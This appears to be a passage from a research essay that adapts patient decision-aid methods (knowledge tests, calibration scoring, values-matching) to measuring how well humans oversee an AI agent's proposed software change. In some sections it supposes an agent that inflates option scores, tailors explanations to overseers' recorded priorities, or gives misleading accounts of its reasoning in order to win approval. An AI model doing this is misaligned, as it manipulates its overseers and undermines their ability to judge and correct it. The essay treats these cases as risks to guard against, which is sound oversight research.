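The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which was often easy to beat. Usual care could mean general information, a risk assessment, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on an unrelated topic, or nothing. The trials show that a carefully made aid is better than what patients would otherwise get, but they don't show which of two aids is better. A company choosing between the two explanations of the retry rule would need to compare them directly.

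Stacey and colleagues found that decision aids made people 12% less likely to choose a common screening test for prostate cancer and 65% more likely to start a new diabetes medication, though the diabetes figure comes from only 447 people. Neither change is good or bad in itself. Sepucha and colleagues criticize some trials for reporting only the change in uptake, without checking whether the choices fitted patients' goals better. Using an approval rate to measure oversight has the same weakness.

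Better information didn't seem to lower satisfaction either. In the 2017 edition, patients who used decision aids were at least as satisfied as other patients. This doesn't contradict Weeks and colleagues, whose patients needed to hear worse news than most decision aids contain.

Gains in knowledge and in feeling informed may also have diverged across successive editions. Knowledge clearly improved in each one, but the average gain fell from 13.8 points in the 2011 edition, which Sepucha and colleagues summarise, to 13.3 in 2017 and 11.9 in 2024. Meanwhile, the reduction in feeling uninformed grew from 6.4 points to 9.3 and then 10.0. The margins of error overlap, so this may well be chance, or it may reflect a change in the mix of trials.

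The averages can't show whether the patients who felt better informed were the ones who had learned more. *An interactive, online decision aid assessing patient goals and preferences* (2024), a small pilot with patients considering treatments for a narrowed heart valve, gives some reason for hope. Before patients used the aid, how much they knew did not correlate with how much they thought they knew (−0.02). After they had used it and seen their clinician, the correlation was 0.51. The consultation may have contributed as much as the aid to this change, and only about 22 patients reached the final survey. An AI explanation that helped overseers judge their own knowledge would still be valuable, because they would know when to ask for help.

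Decision aids also have practical drawbacks. Using one during a consultation added an average of 1.5 minutes, which hardly matters before surgery but would be impossible for the people who had 15 seconds to check each student's answer. People may also ignore an aid. In *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (2026), a trial in clinics that care for disadvantaged patients, only 44% of those assigned to the aid looked at it.

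### How good are the measures?

A measure must at least be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it should. Researchers in one trial checked the validity of a test of knowledge about enlarged prostates by giving it to urology nurses, who scored far higher than the patients. If the nurses had done no better, the test would probably have been measuring something other than knowledge.

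Few trials report evidence that their measures of decisions are reliable or valid. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) examined 49 trials from the 2014 and 2017 editions of the Cochrane review. The trials used 273 measures related to decisions, of which 109 covered the process, knowledge or fit with values. The trial papers reported evidence of reliability for 23% of those 109 and of validity for 6%. An earlier review of 86 trials had found 21% for reliability and 16% for validity, so reporting on validity had declined.

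These figures describe what the trial papers reported, and some of the measures may have good evidence elsewhere. Trenaman and colleagues gave a paper credit if it cited such evidence, but they didn't look up the earlier publications. The trials also predate a 2018 checklist of what researchers should report, which includes this information.

Evidence of reliability is scarcest for the measures that would be most useful for judging explanations. A third of the process measures had such evidence, largely because of the Decisional Conflict Scale, a well-studied questionnaire about how unsure or uninformed people feel. Only 6 of the 48 knowledge measures and 1 of the 12 measures of fit with values had it. Twenty of the knowledge measures cited no earlier version, so many researchers had apparently written their own questions. Some of this is unavoidable, because a test about prostate surgery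 is no use for studying people who are choosing a diabetes drug. But a 12-point average gain in knowledge is hard to interpret when the tests differ in content and difficulty.

Sprosen, Re and colleagues found much the same problems in a newer review, *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (2026). They brought together 16 systematic reviews and concluded that there is still no consensus on how to define or measure an informed choice. No two definitions matched, even for the same concept. Knowledge was among the elements measured most often, but researchers often neglected whether a choice fit the person's values, even though their own definitions required it. The most recent of the 16 reviews dates from 2021, so practice may have improved since.

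Part of the disagreement is about how much people need to know. Sprosen and colleagues cite a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. Overseers might differ just as much in whether they want to read about test coverage.

Even a well-tested medical questionnaire would need retesting before anyone used it with overseers. Trenaman and colleagues stress that reliability and validity are properties of the data from a particular use, and depend on the people, the setting and how researchers ask the questions. For example, patients who say they feel sure about breast surgery have often had days to think about it, while an engineer who says the same about the retry rule may have only glanced at it between two other approvals.

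## What should a knowledge test ask an overseer?

An overseer can know a lot about an AI agent without knowing what they need to make the decision. One engineer might know that the payment agent is a language model that keeps revising its code until the automated tests pass. A colleague who has worked with it for months might correctly predict that it will recommend an immediate release. Neither would know from this that the new retry rule could charge customers twice.

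To choose between releasing the rule, trying it on a small share of payments and holding it, the overseer needs to know what each option could lead to and how likely each outcome is. Knowing how the agent works helps mainly in estimating those odds. For example, someone who knows that the agent stops once the tests pass has a reason to ask what the tests left out. Predicting the agent's output, the task that Buçinca and colleagues gave some of their volunteers, matters more when the decision is about the agent itself. If the company is considering letting the agent release changes without approval, the agent's future outputs are the consequences to worry about.

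Similarly, medical researchers test what patients considering a knee replacement know about pain, recovery and complications, but not what they know about how the surgeon arrived at a recommendation.

Knowledge tests use factual questions because people are poor judges of what they know. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) reports a survey of 2,575 Americans aged 40 and over who had recently made a decision about medication, cancer screening or surgery. More than a third rated themselves 10 out of 10 for being informed. People with higher knowledge scores were no more likely to give themselves that rating (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.42), but people who trusted their doctor were. There may be a real link between knowledge and feeling informed for surgery, where the odds ratio was 3.07, but the estimate is uncertain and the interval includes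 1, which would mean no link (0.90 to 10.54).

### A test for patients considering a new hip or knee

Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) built one of these tests in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*. They reviewed the medical evidence and held focus groups with patients to collect facts that might matter. Then 88 patients and 51 clinical experts rated the facts, and survey specialists turned the key ones into questions. Finally, with an interviewer watching, ten patients filled in a draft and explained how they had understood each question.

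*Measuring Decision Quality* (Sepucha and Fowler, 2013) sorts the facts for knowledge tests into five groups: the disease, the choices, their benefits, their harms, and the decision situation, such as how urgent it is. Several questions concern odds, expressed as numbers of people out of 100. The table shows how many people answered each of five questions correctly. The first two columns come from an American survey, and the last two from a Canadian trial that gave some patients a decision aid and others only a hospital booklet.

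| Question (and correct answer) | Doctors and nurses | Patients | Trial patients without the aid | Trial patients with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens to the pain without surgery? (It gets worse) | 87% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| How many months until most people return to their usual activities? (3 to 9) | 63% | 62% | 41% | 72% |
| Out of 100 people, how many have less pain when walking after surgery? (76 to 100) | 80% | 66% | 58% | 77% |
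| How many need the joint replaced again within 15 years? (Less than half, or almost none) | 91% | 48% | 41% | 67% |
| Out of 100 people, how many have a serious complication within three months? (Fewer than 5) | 69% | 43% | 44% | 74% |

Each question is worth one point, divided among its parts if it has several. The score is the percentage of available points earned. An answer of "I am not sure" earns no points, and anyone who skipped more than half the questions receives no score.

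People can also score points by guessing. A common correction subtracts W/(k − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and k is the number of choices per question. Someone who guesses on 12 questions with four choices each gets 3 right and 9 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 3 − 9/3 = 0. The hip and knee test has no such correction. For a similar test about breast cancer surgery, described in *Measuring decision quality*, Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) gave each blank answer 1/k of a point, which is what a guess would earn on average. Sepucha and Fowler count blanks as wrong. Patients left fewer than 2% of the questions blank in both studies, so this choice hardly affects the results.

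Sepucha and colleagues checked the validity of the hip and knee test by comparing groups that ought to differ. Doctors and nurses averaged 78%, compared with 61% for patients. In the trial, patients with the decision aid averaged 68%, compared with 54% for those without it. When some patients retook the test four to six weeks later, their two sets of scores agreed fairly well, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The researchers dropped a question about medical imaging because only 43% of the doctors and nurses got it right.

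The breast cancer researchers considered a question too easy if more than 80% of healthy volunteers could answer it, and too hard if fewer than half of the professionals could. Patients scored 53% on the resulting test, only slightly higher than the healthy volunteers (49%), while the professionals scored 88%. The volunteers worked at one of the participating hospitals, and the patients had made their decisions about two and a half years earlier. Only 57% of these patients knew that survival was the same with either operation. In another study that Sepucha and colleagues cite, 98% of patients who had just seen a decision aid knew this. Researchers who want to know what an overseer understood when approving a change should therefore ask soon afterwards.

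Researchers disagree about Cronbach's alpha, a common check on reliability that measures how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate. *The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* reports an alpha of 0.73 as evidence that its nine questions were reliable. Sepucha and Fowler don't use alpha for knowledge, because the questions cover separate facts. Their view seems right for overseers too, since someone can know about the staged rollout without knowing about double payments, and a working test should show that difference.

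### Who decides which facts are essential?

Patients and professionals often disagree about which facts matter most. For example, most people can walk with less pain after a hip or knee replacement. According to the Health Decision Sciences Center's *Decision Quality*, 88% of professionals put that fact among their top three, but only 51% of patients did. Every fact was in the top three for some people but not all.

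Disagreement between patients and professionals is a serious objection to leaving the choice of questions to experts, but disagreement about how to rank facts is easier to accept than disagreement about which facts to include. *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010) identified 38 facts for three decisions. Patients and professionals disagreed about the importance of several, but overall they found the lists accurate and complete. The surveys were small, with an average of 17 patients and 21 professionals each.

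For the payment system, the company could ask engineers, the support staff who handle refunds, and someone who represents customers what the test should cover. The team that built the agent should contribute but not have the final say, since it has an interest in leaving out awkward questions. The overseer's own view isn't enough either, because people can't suggest a question about a risk they have never heard of.

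Someone must also keep the answers up to date. In the 2011 version of the knee test, the correct recovery time was three to nine months. In the version that Sepucha and Fowler reproduce, it is two to six. A patient who answered "eight months" would be right on the first and wrong on the second. The facts about a software change may be out of date within days.

### Six questions about the retry rule

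Like many medical knowledge tests, the one below is new, and nobody has validated it.

Suppose the new rule would retry about 2,000 payments a day. The payments team checks its records and finds that in 3% of such cases the bank has already taken the money but confirms late. If the new code doesn't handle these cases properly, those customers will pay twice. The agent recommends releasing the rule to everyone today.

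| What the question covers | Question | Correct answer | A tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Options left out | What could you do other than release the rule to everyone today? | Hold it, or try it on 5% of payments for a day | Only hold it |
| 2. Size of the main risk | If the code mishandles late confirmations, how many of every 100 retried payments will customers make twice? | About 3 | Fewer than 1 |
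| 3. What the company trades for speed | What would the company give up by releasing today, without a one-day trial? | The chance to find a fault while it affects few customers | Nothing, because the tests passed |
| 4. What people can undo | If you switch the rule off after a bad release, what is left to fix? | Refunds for customers who have already paid twice | Nothing, because the old code is back |
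| 5. What the AI doesn't know | Which situation did the agent never test? | A bank that takes the money but confirms late | A bank that refuses the payment |
| 6. Evidence that would change the recommendation | Which finding would be the best reason to hold the rule? | In a simulation, a late confirmation leads to a second payment | Losses from slow banks rose last week |

A full version would offer about four answers to each question, along with "I am not sure". The company could then try it on payments engineers and on people who hadn't seen any explanation, and drop questions that were too hard for the engineers or too easy for the others.

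The confident explanation of the retry rule answers none of these questions. The longer one clearly answers questions 1, 3 and 5, and a careful reader could work out the answer to question 6. But it leaves out the 3% and the refunds. Its writer might have noticed these gaps by drafting the questions first.

Someone can get a high total score and still lack important knowledge. A person who misses only question 5 scores 83% but doesn't know the main reason for caution. *The effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, the plan for a trial on breast cancer screening, requires more than a total score for adequate knowledge. Women need at least half the marks, including at least one for a numerical question on each of three outcomes: deaths prevented, false alarms, and overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). The payment company could likewise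 require correct answers to questions 2 and 5.

Other pass marks are more arbitrary. The Health Decision Sciences Center says researchers often set the mark at the average score of people who have seen a decision aid, but then a poor aid lowers the standard. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, used five questions about hip or knee surgery and required a score above 60%, or at least four right answers. In their Danish trial of 581 patients, 58% passed whether or not their surgeon had been assigned to use a decision aid. The average gain Cochrane found therefore doesn't hold for every aid.

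A short test also measures one person's knowledge less reliably. Cutting the breast cancer test to five questions lowered its consistency on retesting from 0.70 to 0.60, below the researchers' target of 0.7. Six questions may be enough to compare groups that saw different explanations, but not to certify an individual overseer. Overseers couldn't answer them before every approval either, since even the hip and knee test took patients four and a half minutes on average. The questions would be more useful in a study, or on an occasional sample of important decisions.

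### How sure were they?

The hip and knee test scores "I am not sure" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. On the question about serious complications, 30% of the surveyed patients said they weren't sure, and another 24% thought complications were more common than they are. To tell unsure overseers from mistaken ones, researchers could ask overseers after each question how likely their answer is to be right.

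One way to score this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. The penalty for each answer is the squared difference between the overseer's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Suppose two overseers both get question 2 wrong and questions 4 and 5 right.

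| Question | Result | First overseer's confidence | Penalty | Second overseer's confidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong | 90% | 0.81 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 5 | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.29** | | **0.10** |

The two overseers have the same knowledge score, but the first would have done better by saying "50%" every time, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25.

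The Brier score combines knowledge with calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. If someone gives many answers with the same confidence c, and a share f of them are right, the Brier score is (c − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term measures poor calibration. An overseer who is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time scores 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, of which 0.09 comes from overconfidence.

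A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that an overseer knows much. Someone who guesses among four choices and says "25%" each time will score about 0.19, the same as someone who is right three quarters of the time and says "75%". Researchers should report the Brier score beside the knowledge score. They also need far more than three answers to estimate calibration, which a single overseer could provide by answering questions about many proposals.

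### Is 3% a lot?

An overseer might answer question 2 correctly without realizing how much harm 3% can do. With 2,000 retried payments a day, it means that 60 customers a day pay twice. That is a serious problem if the company normally has two such cases a day.

Psychologists would say that this overseer has verbatim knowledge without the gist. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store information both as exact words or numbers (verbatim) and as its essential meaning (gist). Several medical teams have used the theory to design knowledge tests, including those in *Improving women's knowledge about prenatal screening* and in Smith, Barratt and colleagues' *A theoretical framework for measuring knowledge in screening decision aid trials*.

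Researchers can give credit for the gist even when the number is wrong. In *A pre-post study testing a lung cancer screening decision aid*, people estimated how many deaths screening prevents per 1,000 people screened. The researchers accepted any answer up to 30, ten times the figure in the aid, because they mainly wanted people to understand that few of those screened benefit. For the retry rule, a gist question might be whether a faulty release would cause fewer double payments than the company has now, about the same number, or many more. An overseer who misremembers 3% as 5% could still answer correctly.

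Sometimes the exact number does matter. A one-day trial with 5% of payments would involve about 100 retries. If the fault affects 3% of them, the chance that at least one customer pays twice during the trial is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it affects only 0.3%, the chance falls to about 26%, and a day without complaints would be weak evidence that the rule was safe. Someone who knew only that the risk was "serious" couldn't tell whether one day was long enough.

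A test can include both conceptual and numerical questions. *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography* describes one with 11 marks for each. The researchers had planned to have women write in their own figures, but switched to multiple choice after women in a pilot study greatly overestimated the benefits of screening and underestimated the harms. This probably made the questions easier, but people can also use the listed choices to guess which answers are plausible, so the format may hide some of the misunderstanding found in the pilot.

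In Quan and Chin's *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026), people uncovered facts about two options one at a time and took notes, which a language model summarised either as gist or in more literal detail. In two experiments with 54 participants each, people chose more accurately and felt more confident with the AI's help than without it, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would be worthwhile. Those who got detailed summaries explored more, while those who got the gist seemed to combine the information more efficiently. The participants were choosing for themselves, not checking an AI's proposal, so it is unclear which kind of summary would suit an overseer.

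### When a good score is misleading

A team that knows the test questions can write an explanation that supplies the answers and little else. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that their hip and knee questions cover key facts but not deeper comprehension. Their trial also used a decision aid from a foundation that paid or funded several of the researchers, so the people who wrote the aid and the test may have had much the same facts in mind. That overlap is fine if the facts are essential, but the 14-point gain may overstate how much better patients understood the decision as a whole.

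Researchers can withhold some questions from whoever writes the explanation, whether a person or a model. These questions should require the overseer to use a fact instead of repeating it. For example, researchers could ask, "The rule retries a payment after 30 seconds. A bank takes the money immediately but confirms after 40 seconds. How many times does the customer pay?" Someone who has only memorised the phrase "late confirmation" may not realise that the answer could be twice.

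Some overseers are experts who would score well without any explanation. Researchers need a control group that sees only the proposal, or they will credit the explanation with knowledge people already had. If the control group does just as well, the company can shorten the explanation or drop it, at least for those experts. But in the hip and knee studies, doctors and nurses did slightly worse on the complications question than patients who had seen the decision aid. And a payments engineer may understand late confirmations but not know whether this agent tested for them.

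Taking the test can also change an overseer's decision. An overseer may not consider refunds until question 4 mentions them, and then choose the staged rollout because of the question, not the explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign both who sees the explanation and who takes the test before deciding. Those not assigned to take it before could take it after, although someone who has just approved a release has a motive to remember the risk as small. If the questions improve decisions even without an explanation, the company should consider using them as a checklist.

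## How can one tell whether a decision fits the values it should serve?

An overseer could answer all six questions about the retry rule correctly and still choose badly. The overseer may know that a faulty release would charge about 60 customers a day twice, but whether to release the rule today also depends on how much the company minds double charges compared with another day of lost payments. Medical researchers mostly measure values concordance, the fit between a choice and its goals, in one of three ways, which can give different answers about the same person.

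### Attitudes, goals and predictions

Marteau and colleagues introduced the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice in 2001. It combines knowledge, attitude and action, usually for a decision about a screening test. As Sprosen and colleagues describe it, people answer eight knowledge questions and rate the test on four seven-point scales, and researchers record whether they then take it. The researchers class each person's knowledge as good or poor and each attitude as positive or negative. A choice counts as informed if the person has good knowledge and acts in line with their attitude, either by taking a test they view positively or by declining one they view negatively.

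Whether a choice counts as informed depends largely on the criteria researchers set. In *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening*, a trial with pregnant women, more than five right answers out of ten counted as good knowledge. The researchers called this threshold pragmatic, since one could also argue for requiring all ten. *Translation and adaptation of the multidimensional measure of informed choice* describes a Norwegian version that adds a compulsory question about which conditions the test covers, requires people to have deliberated, and excludes anyone with a neutral attitude. A woman with six right answers and a neutral attitude could therefore count as informed in one study and uninformed in another, and be excluded from a third.

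The attitude scales have a more serious weakness for judging explanations. People use them to rate the test as beneficial or harmful, desirable or undesirable, so the scales measure what people think of an option, not what they want from it. Someone persuaded by a leaflet to like the test will rate it positively, take it and appear consistent. Only the knowledge questions could then reveal a problem.

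With matching, researchers avoid this by first asking people what matters to them and then checking whether they chose the option that serves it. For example, a woman with early breast cancer who most wants to avoid radiation has a better chance of doing so with a mastectomy (removal of the breast) than with a lumpectomy (removal of the tumour, usually followed by radiation). Matching accounted for about half of the work on values concordance in two reviews, from 2010 and 2015, that Sprosen and colleagues summarise. Fewer than half of the studies in either review also tested knowledge. Without such a test, a choice can look concordant even though the person was wrong about what the option would do.

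The remaining approach is to predict people's choices from their goals with a statistical model. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues did this in the breast cancer study that also produced their knowledge test. Patients rated goals such as keeping the breast, removing it for peace of mind and avoiding radiation from 0 to 10. The researchers used these ratings and the stage of the cancer to estimate each patient's probability of having had a mastectomy. Each extra point for "peace of mind" multiplied the odds of mastectomy by 1.88, so five extra points multiplied them by about 23. A patient's treatment counted as concordant if it was the more probable one according to the model.

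By this standard, 89% of patients had treatment that matched their goals. That is less impressive than it looks, because 272 of the 383 patients analyzed had a lumpectomy, so predicting a lumpectomy for everyone would have been right 71% of the time. The patients also rated their goals years after the decision, and some may have come to value whatever they had chosen. One goal, removing the breast for peace of mind, nearly restates the choice itself, and patients who had a mastectomy rated it 9.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for the others.

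Patients with concordant treatment were about as confident as other patients that they had decided correctly (9.12 against 9.07 out of 10), and were not significantly more likely to say they would choose the same operation again. This may only mean that nearly everyone was confident. Sepucha and colleagues intend the score for comparing groups, such as the patients of two hospitals, not for judging one person's decision.

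A model fitted to people's decisions uses what they actually did as its standard. If most payment overseers approve proposals by reflex, the model will predict approval, and an overseer who rejects a proposal after thinking it through will seem to have made a decision that doesn't fit the values.

### Weights for the retry rule

The payment company could use matching. Suppose it has three goals for any release: avoiding outages (and other faults, such as double charges), speed, and reversibility. Before reading anything from the agent, the overseer gives the goals weights that add up to 1. The payments team scores each option from 0 to 10 on each goal. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the goal's weight. The total for immediate approval is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.1.

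| | Avoiding outages | Speed | Reversibility | Total, first weights | Total, restated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight before reading** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | | |
| **Weight after reading** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | | |
| Approve now | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4.1 | **7.5** |
| Staged rollout | 8 | 7 | 8 | **7.7** | 7.3 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

With the first weights, the staged rollout is clearly best. The overseer then reads the confident explanation, which emphasizes the payments the company is losing, and approves the rule at once. If a researcher asks about goals only after this, the overseer gives the restated weights, under which immediate approval scores highest and the decision looks concordant. The options' scores have not changed, and the overseer has learned nothing new about what any of the options would do. Researchers can detect this only if they record the weights before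 the overseer reads the explanation.

The size of a mismatch also matters. Under the first weights, approving now falls 3.6 points short of the best option, while holding falls only 1 point short. A measure that records only "fits" or "doesn't fit" would give both the same result. The arithmetic can also show how far someone's priorities must shift before the answer changes. With these scores, immediate approval beats the staged rollout only if speed carries at least two thirds of the total weight. An overseer who first gave speed a weight of 0.3 and then chose immediate approval has either changed priorities substantially or chosen without considering the goals.

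Now suppose that this overseer is an experienced engineer who gets four of the six knowledge questions right, but not the one about what the agent never tested. The company also has a statistical model of past decisions, made mostly under deadline pressure. The three approaches, with small variations, produce these results for the same approval:

| Measure | Detail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, attitude and action | More than half the answers must be right | Informed choice |
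| Knowledge, attitude and action | The question on untested situations is compulsory | Uninformed choice |
| Matching goals to options | Weights from before the explanation | Poor fit |
| Matching goals to options | Weights from after the explanation | Good fit |
| Statistical model | Overseers with similar goals usually approved at once | Good fit |

A company that picks its measure after seeing the results could defend almost any explanation. Before the study starts, it should choose the measure, the cut-off and when to ask the questions.

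### Do exercises on values help?

Many patient decision aids include a values clarification method, an exercise that helps people work out what matters to them. Patients might list pros and cons, rank the features of each treatment, or divide a fixed number of points among those features. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials that compared 43 such exercises with no exercise or with only a suggestion to think about what mattered. These comparisons isolate the effect of the exercise, whereas the Cochrane finding that decision aids make well-informed choices that fit patients' values more likely applies to the aids as a whole.

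The exercises helped a little. They reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one person in 25. They also lowered decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.29), which is usually considered a small effect, and people disagree about whether lowering decisional conflict is a benefit. The first result comes from 11 of the 43 trials and the second from 14, because the others didn't report the necessary data. In 18 of the 43 trials, people only imagined facing the decision.

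Multicriteria decision analysis improved the fit most. People say how much each goal matters, and a program calculates which option suits them, much as in the table for the retry rule. Witteman and colleagues point out that the advantage may come from the similarity between the method and the measure. If people choose the option that the program calculated from their stated values, their choices will fit those values. This can help someone who is struggling to combine several goals, but it can't show that the values were sound.

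Some exercises made people feel better about a decision without improving it. In experiments that Witteman and others published in 2020, adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Listing pros and cons reduced decisional conflict but didn't bring choices closer to people's values, and neither did rating the features on a scale. When a program then calculated how well each operation fitted their values, decisional conflict fell and choices matched those values better. Overseers might likewise feel clearer about a decision after filling in a form about priorities, but still approve what they would have approved anyway.

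If a company gave its overseers a calculated comparison, it would have to decide who supplies the scores. An agent that wanted its proposal approved, or that training had pushed in that direction, could raise the proposal's scores without changing anyone's weights. With the overseer's first weights, raising the scores of immediate approval to 10 for avoiding outages and 3 for reversibility gives it an overall score of 7.9, just ahead of the staged rollout. The payments team should therefore set the scores, or at least check them. Witteman and colleagues also caution that a fixed list of goals may leave no room for one that matters to the user. The list for the retry rule, for example, omits customers' trust.

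### Learning or steering?

A patient who has just heard a diagnosis may have no settled values to record. An earlier review also called *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) cites considerable evidence that people facing new and complex decisions often lack stable or clear preferences. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues had men with early prostate cancer list the considerations that affected their choice of treatment, once before using a decision aid and once after. Almost all of them changed their list within a few hours, even though they had already talked to a urologist and a radiation oncologist.

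An overseer's first set of weights may not be the true one, because the overseer may say "speed, 0.3" before thinking about the consequences of a slow release. After reading that the company loses thousands of payments whenever a bank responds slowly, the overseer might reasonably care more about speed. If researchers counted every such change as manipulation, they would give the best rating to an explanation that taught people nothing about what was at stake.

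How researchers ask people about their values can also change the answers. Witteman and colleagues describe a trial about prostate cancer screening in which some men made a series of choices between hypothetical tests, while others rated and ranked the tests' features. Making choices left men slightly less likely to name the chance of dying as the most important feature, whereas rating and ranking made it more important to them. Fagerlin and colleagues add that, outside medicine, deliberately weighing pros and cons can draw people's attention to what is easy to put into words and away from what matters most to them.

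Some of the change in how people weight their goals is noise. When Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues asked breast cancer patients to rate their goals again about four weeks later, the reliability of the ratings ranged from 0.61 to 0.87. A study of explanations therefore needs a control group that states its weights twice and, in between, sees the proposal without the explanation.

Several other checks could help distinguish learning from steering. They follow from the meanings of the two words, but nobody has validated them for this purpose.

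- **Reverse the argument.** Researchers could give some overseers an explanation that favours immediate approval and others one that favours holding, with the same facts in both. If people are learning from the facts, the two groups' weights should move in much the same direction. If each group's weights move towards the option its explanation favoured, the explanations are steering them.
- **Supply what was missing.** After the decision, researchers could tell the overseer about late confirmations and ask for the weights again. A weight of 0.7 for speed that falls back to 0.3 was probably never a considered view.
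- **Change the proposal.** An overseer who has really come to care more about speed should apply the same priority next week, when the agent recommends a slow and cautious migration. If speed matters only when it supports the agent's recommendation, the overseer is probably borrowing the agent's reasons.
- **Ask for an exchange rate.** A question such as "How many double charges would you accept in order to recover 1,000 payments a day sooner?" is harder to shift by accident than a weight, because it specifies the amounts. If the answer rises from 5 to 50, researchers can ask which fact justified the increase.

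None of these checks is decisive alone. People forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so a change that fades might still have come from learning. The reversed argument is probably the strongest check, because it uses random assignment and doesn't require researchers to know the overseer's real values. However, researchers do have to carefully write two explanations that present the same facts with different emphasis.

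### Explanations that echo the overseer

An explanation can also influence a decision by appealing to priorities people already have. Personalised explanations are meant to do something like this by presenting the considerations a particular user finds relevant. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested what happens when the fit between an explanation and a user's priorities is artificial.

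Their 167 participants first made decisions without AI, which let the researchers estimate the criteria each person relied on. In the main experiment, participants made an initial decision, saw an AI prediction with an explanation, and then decided again. The researchers left the AI's prediction unchanged but blended the criteria highlighted in the explanation, from entirely the AI's (a strength of 0) to entirely the participant's (a strength of 1). Each person saw ten cases at each of five strengths and didn't know about the adjustment. At a strength of 1, someone who always relied on education to guess a person's income would see an explanation that stressed education, whatever the AI had used.

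| Task | Effect on agreement with the AI | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | Significantly higher at strengths of 0.75 and above | |
| Will these two people want another date? | Higher even at 0.25, and significantly so at 0.75 and above | Participants were more willing to accept the adjustment |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | No significant change | Trust and satisfaction rose; 71.8% objected to the adjustment |

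People agreed more often with the same predictions when the reasons resembled their own. Yang and colleagues also found that closely fitted explanations made participants more uniformly susceptible, which suggests that fitting removes some of the protection overseers provide by thinking differently from one another. On the question about reoffending, people's opinions of the AI improved but their decisions didn't change, so anyone relying on ratings would have seen an improvement that was absent from the decisions.

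The study is limited as evidence about values because its criteria were mostly cues for making a prediction, such as which facts about a person indicate a high income, rather than goals. The dating task comes closest to personal taste. Some of the extra agreement may have helped, if the AI was more accurate than the participants. But the explanations were false accounts of the AI's reasoning and gave people no better grounds for telling good predictions from bad ones.

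People may weigh an adviser's reasons more heavily than its conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants brought everyday dilemmas, such as a conflict between work and time with their children, to AI advisers. The study varied whether an adviser recommended the option that the person's measured values favoured, and whether it reasoned from those values. The most popular adviser, which 40% preferred, used the person's own values to recommend the opposite decision. This preference might be a healthy wish to hear the best case against one's inclination, but it also means that people can like an adviser's reasoning when its recommendation goes against what they want. The preference weakened when people considered giving the same advisers tasks with more autonomy, and they moved towards advisers that matched their values in both reasoning and recommendation.

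These results complicate the advice to record an overseer's weights in advance, because an agent that can read the weights can tailor its case to them. An overseer who cares about speed would hear about recovered payments, and one who cares about reversibility would hear that the old code can be restored in a minute, but nothing about refunds. Neither overseer's weights would change, so comparing them before and after the explanation would not reveal the tailoring. The company should keep the recorded weights away from whatever writes the explanation, and score the options independently of it. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study who learned about the adjustment widely expected it to be disclosed, even for tasks where they found it acceptable. For the question about reoffending, 95.2% thought disclosure necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory.

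### Whose values?

So far the weights have been the overseer's own, but the payment overseer decides on behalf of others. Suppose the company's policy matches the overseer's first weights, the sales department's priorities match the restated ones, and a customer survey gives weights of 0.6 for avoiding outages, 0.1 for speed and 0.3 for reversibility. With the same scores as before, a different option is best under each set of weights.

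| | Company policy | Sales department | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 4.1 | **7.5** | 2.5 |
| Staged rollout | **7.7** | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Hold | 6.7 | 2.9 | **8.7** |

The sales department sincerely holds the weights that looked like the product of a one-sided explanation. So whether immediate approval is concordant depends on who has the authority to set the goals, which no questionnaire can settle. The staged rollout is a reasonable compromise here because it ranks first or a close second for every group. Averaging the three sets of weights would also select it, but that assumes the groups deserve an equal say.

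A weighted total also lets a high score on one goal make up for a very low score on another. Fagerlin and colleagues contrast this with rules that set minimums, which eliminate any option that falls short on one attribute, however good it is otherwise. Minimums are well suited to protecting the interests of people who have no part in the decision. If the company required a score of at least 3 for reversibility, immediate approval would be ruled out, and no argument for speed, whether from the sales department or in a persuasive explanation, could change that. Legal duties to users and the public also fit more naturally as minimums than as weights.

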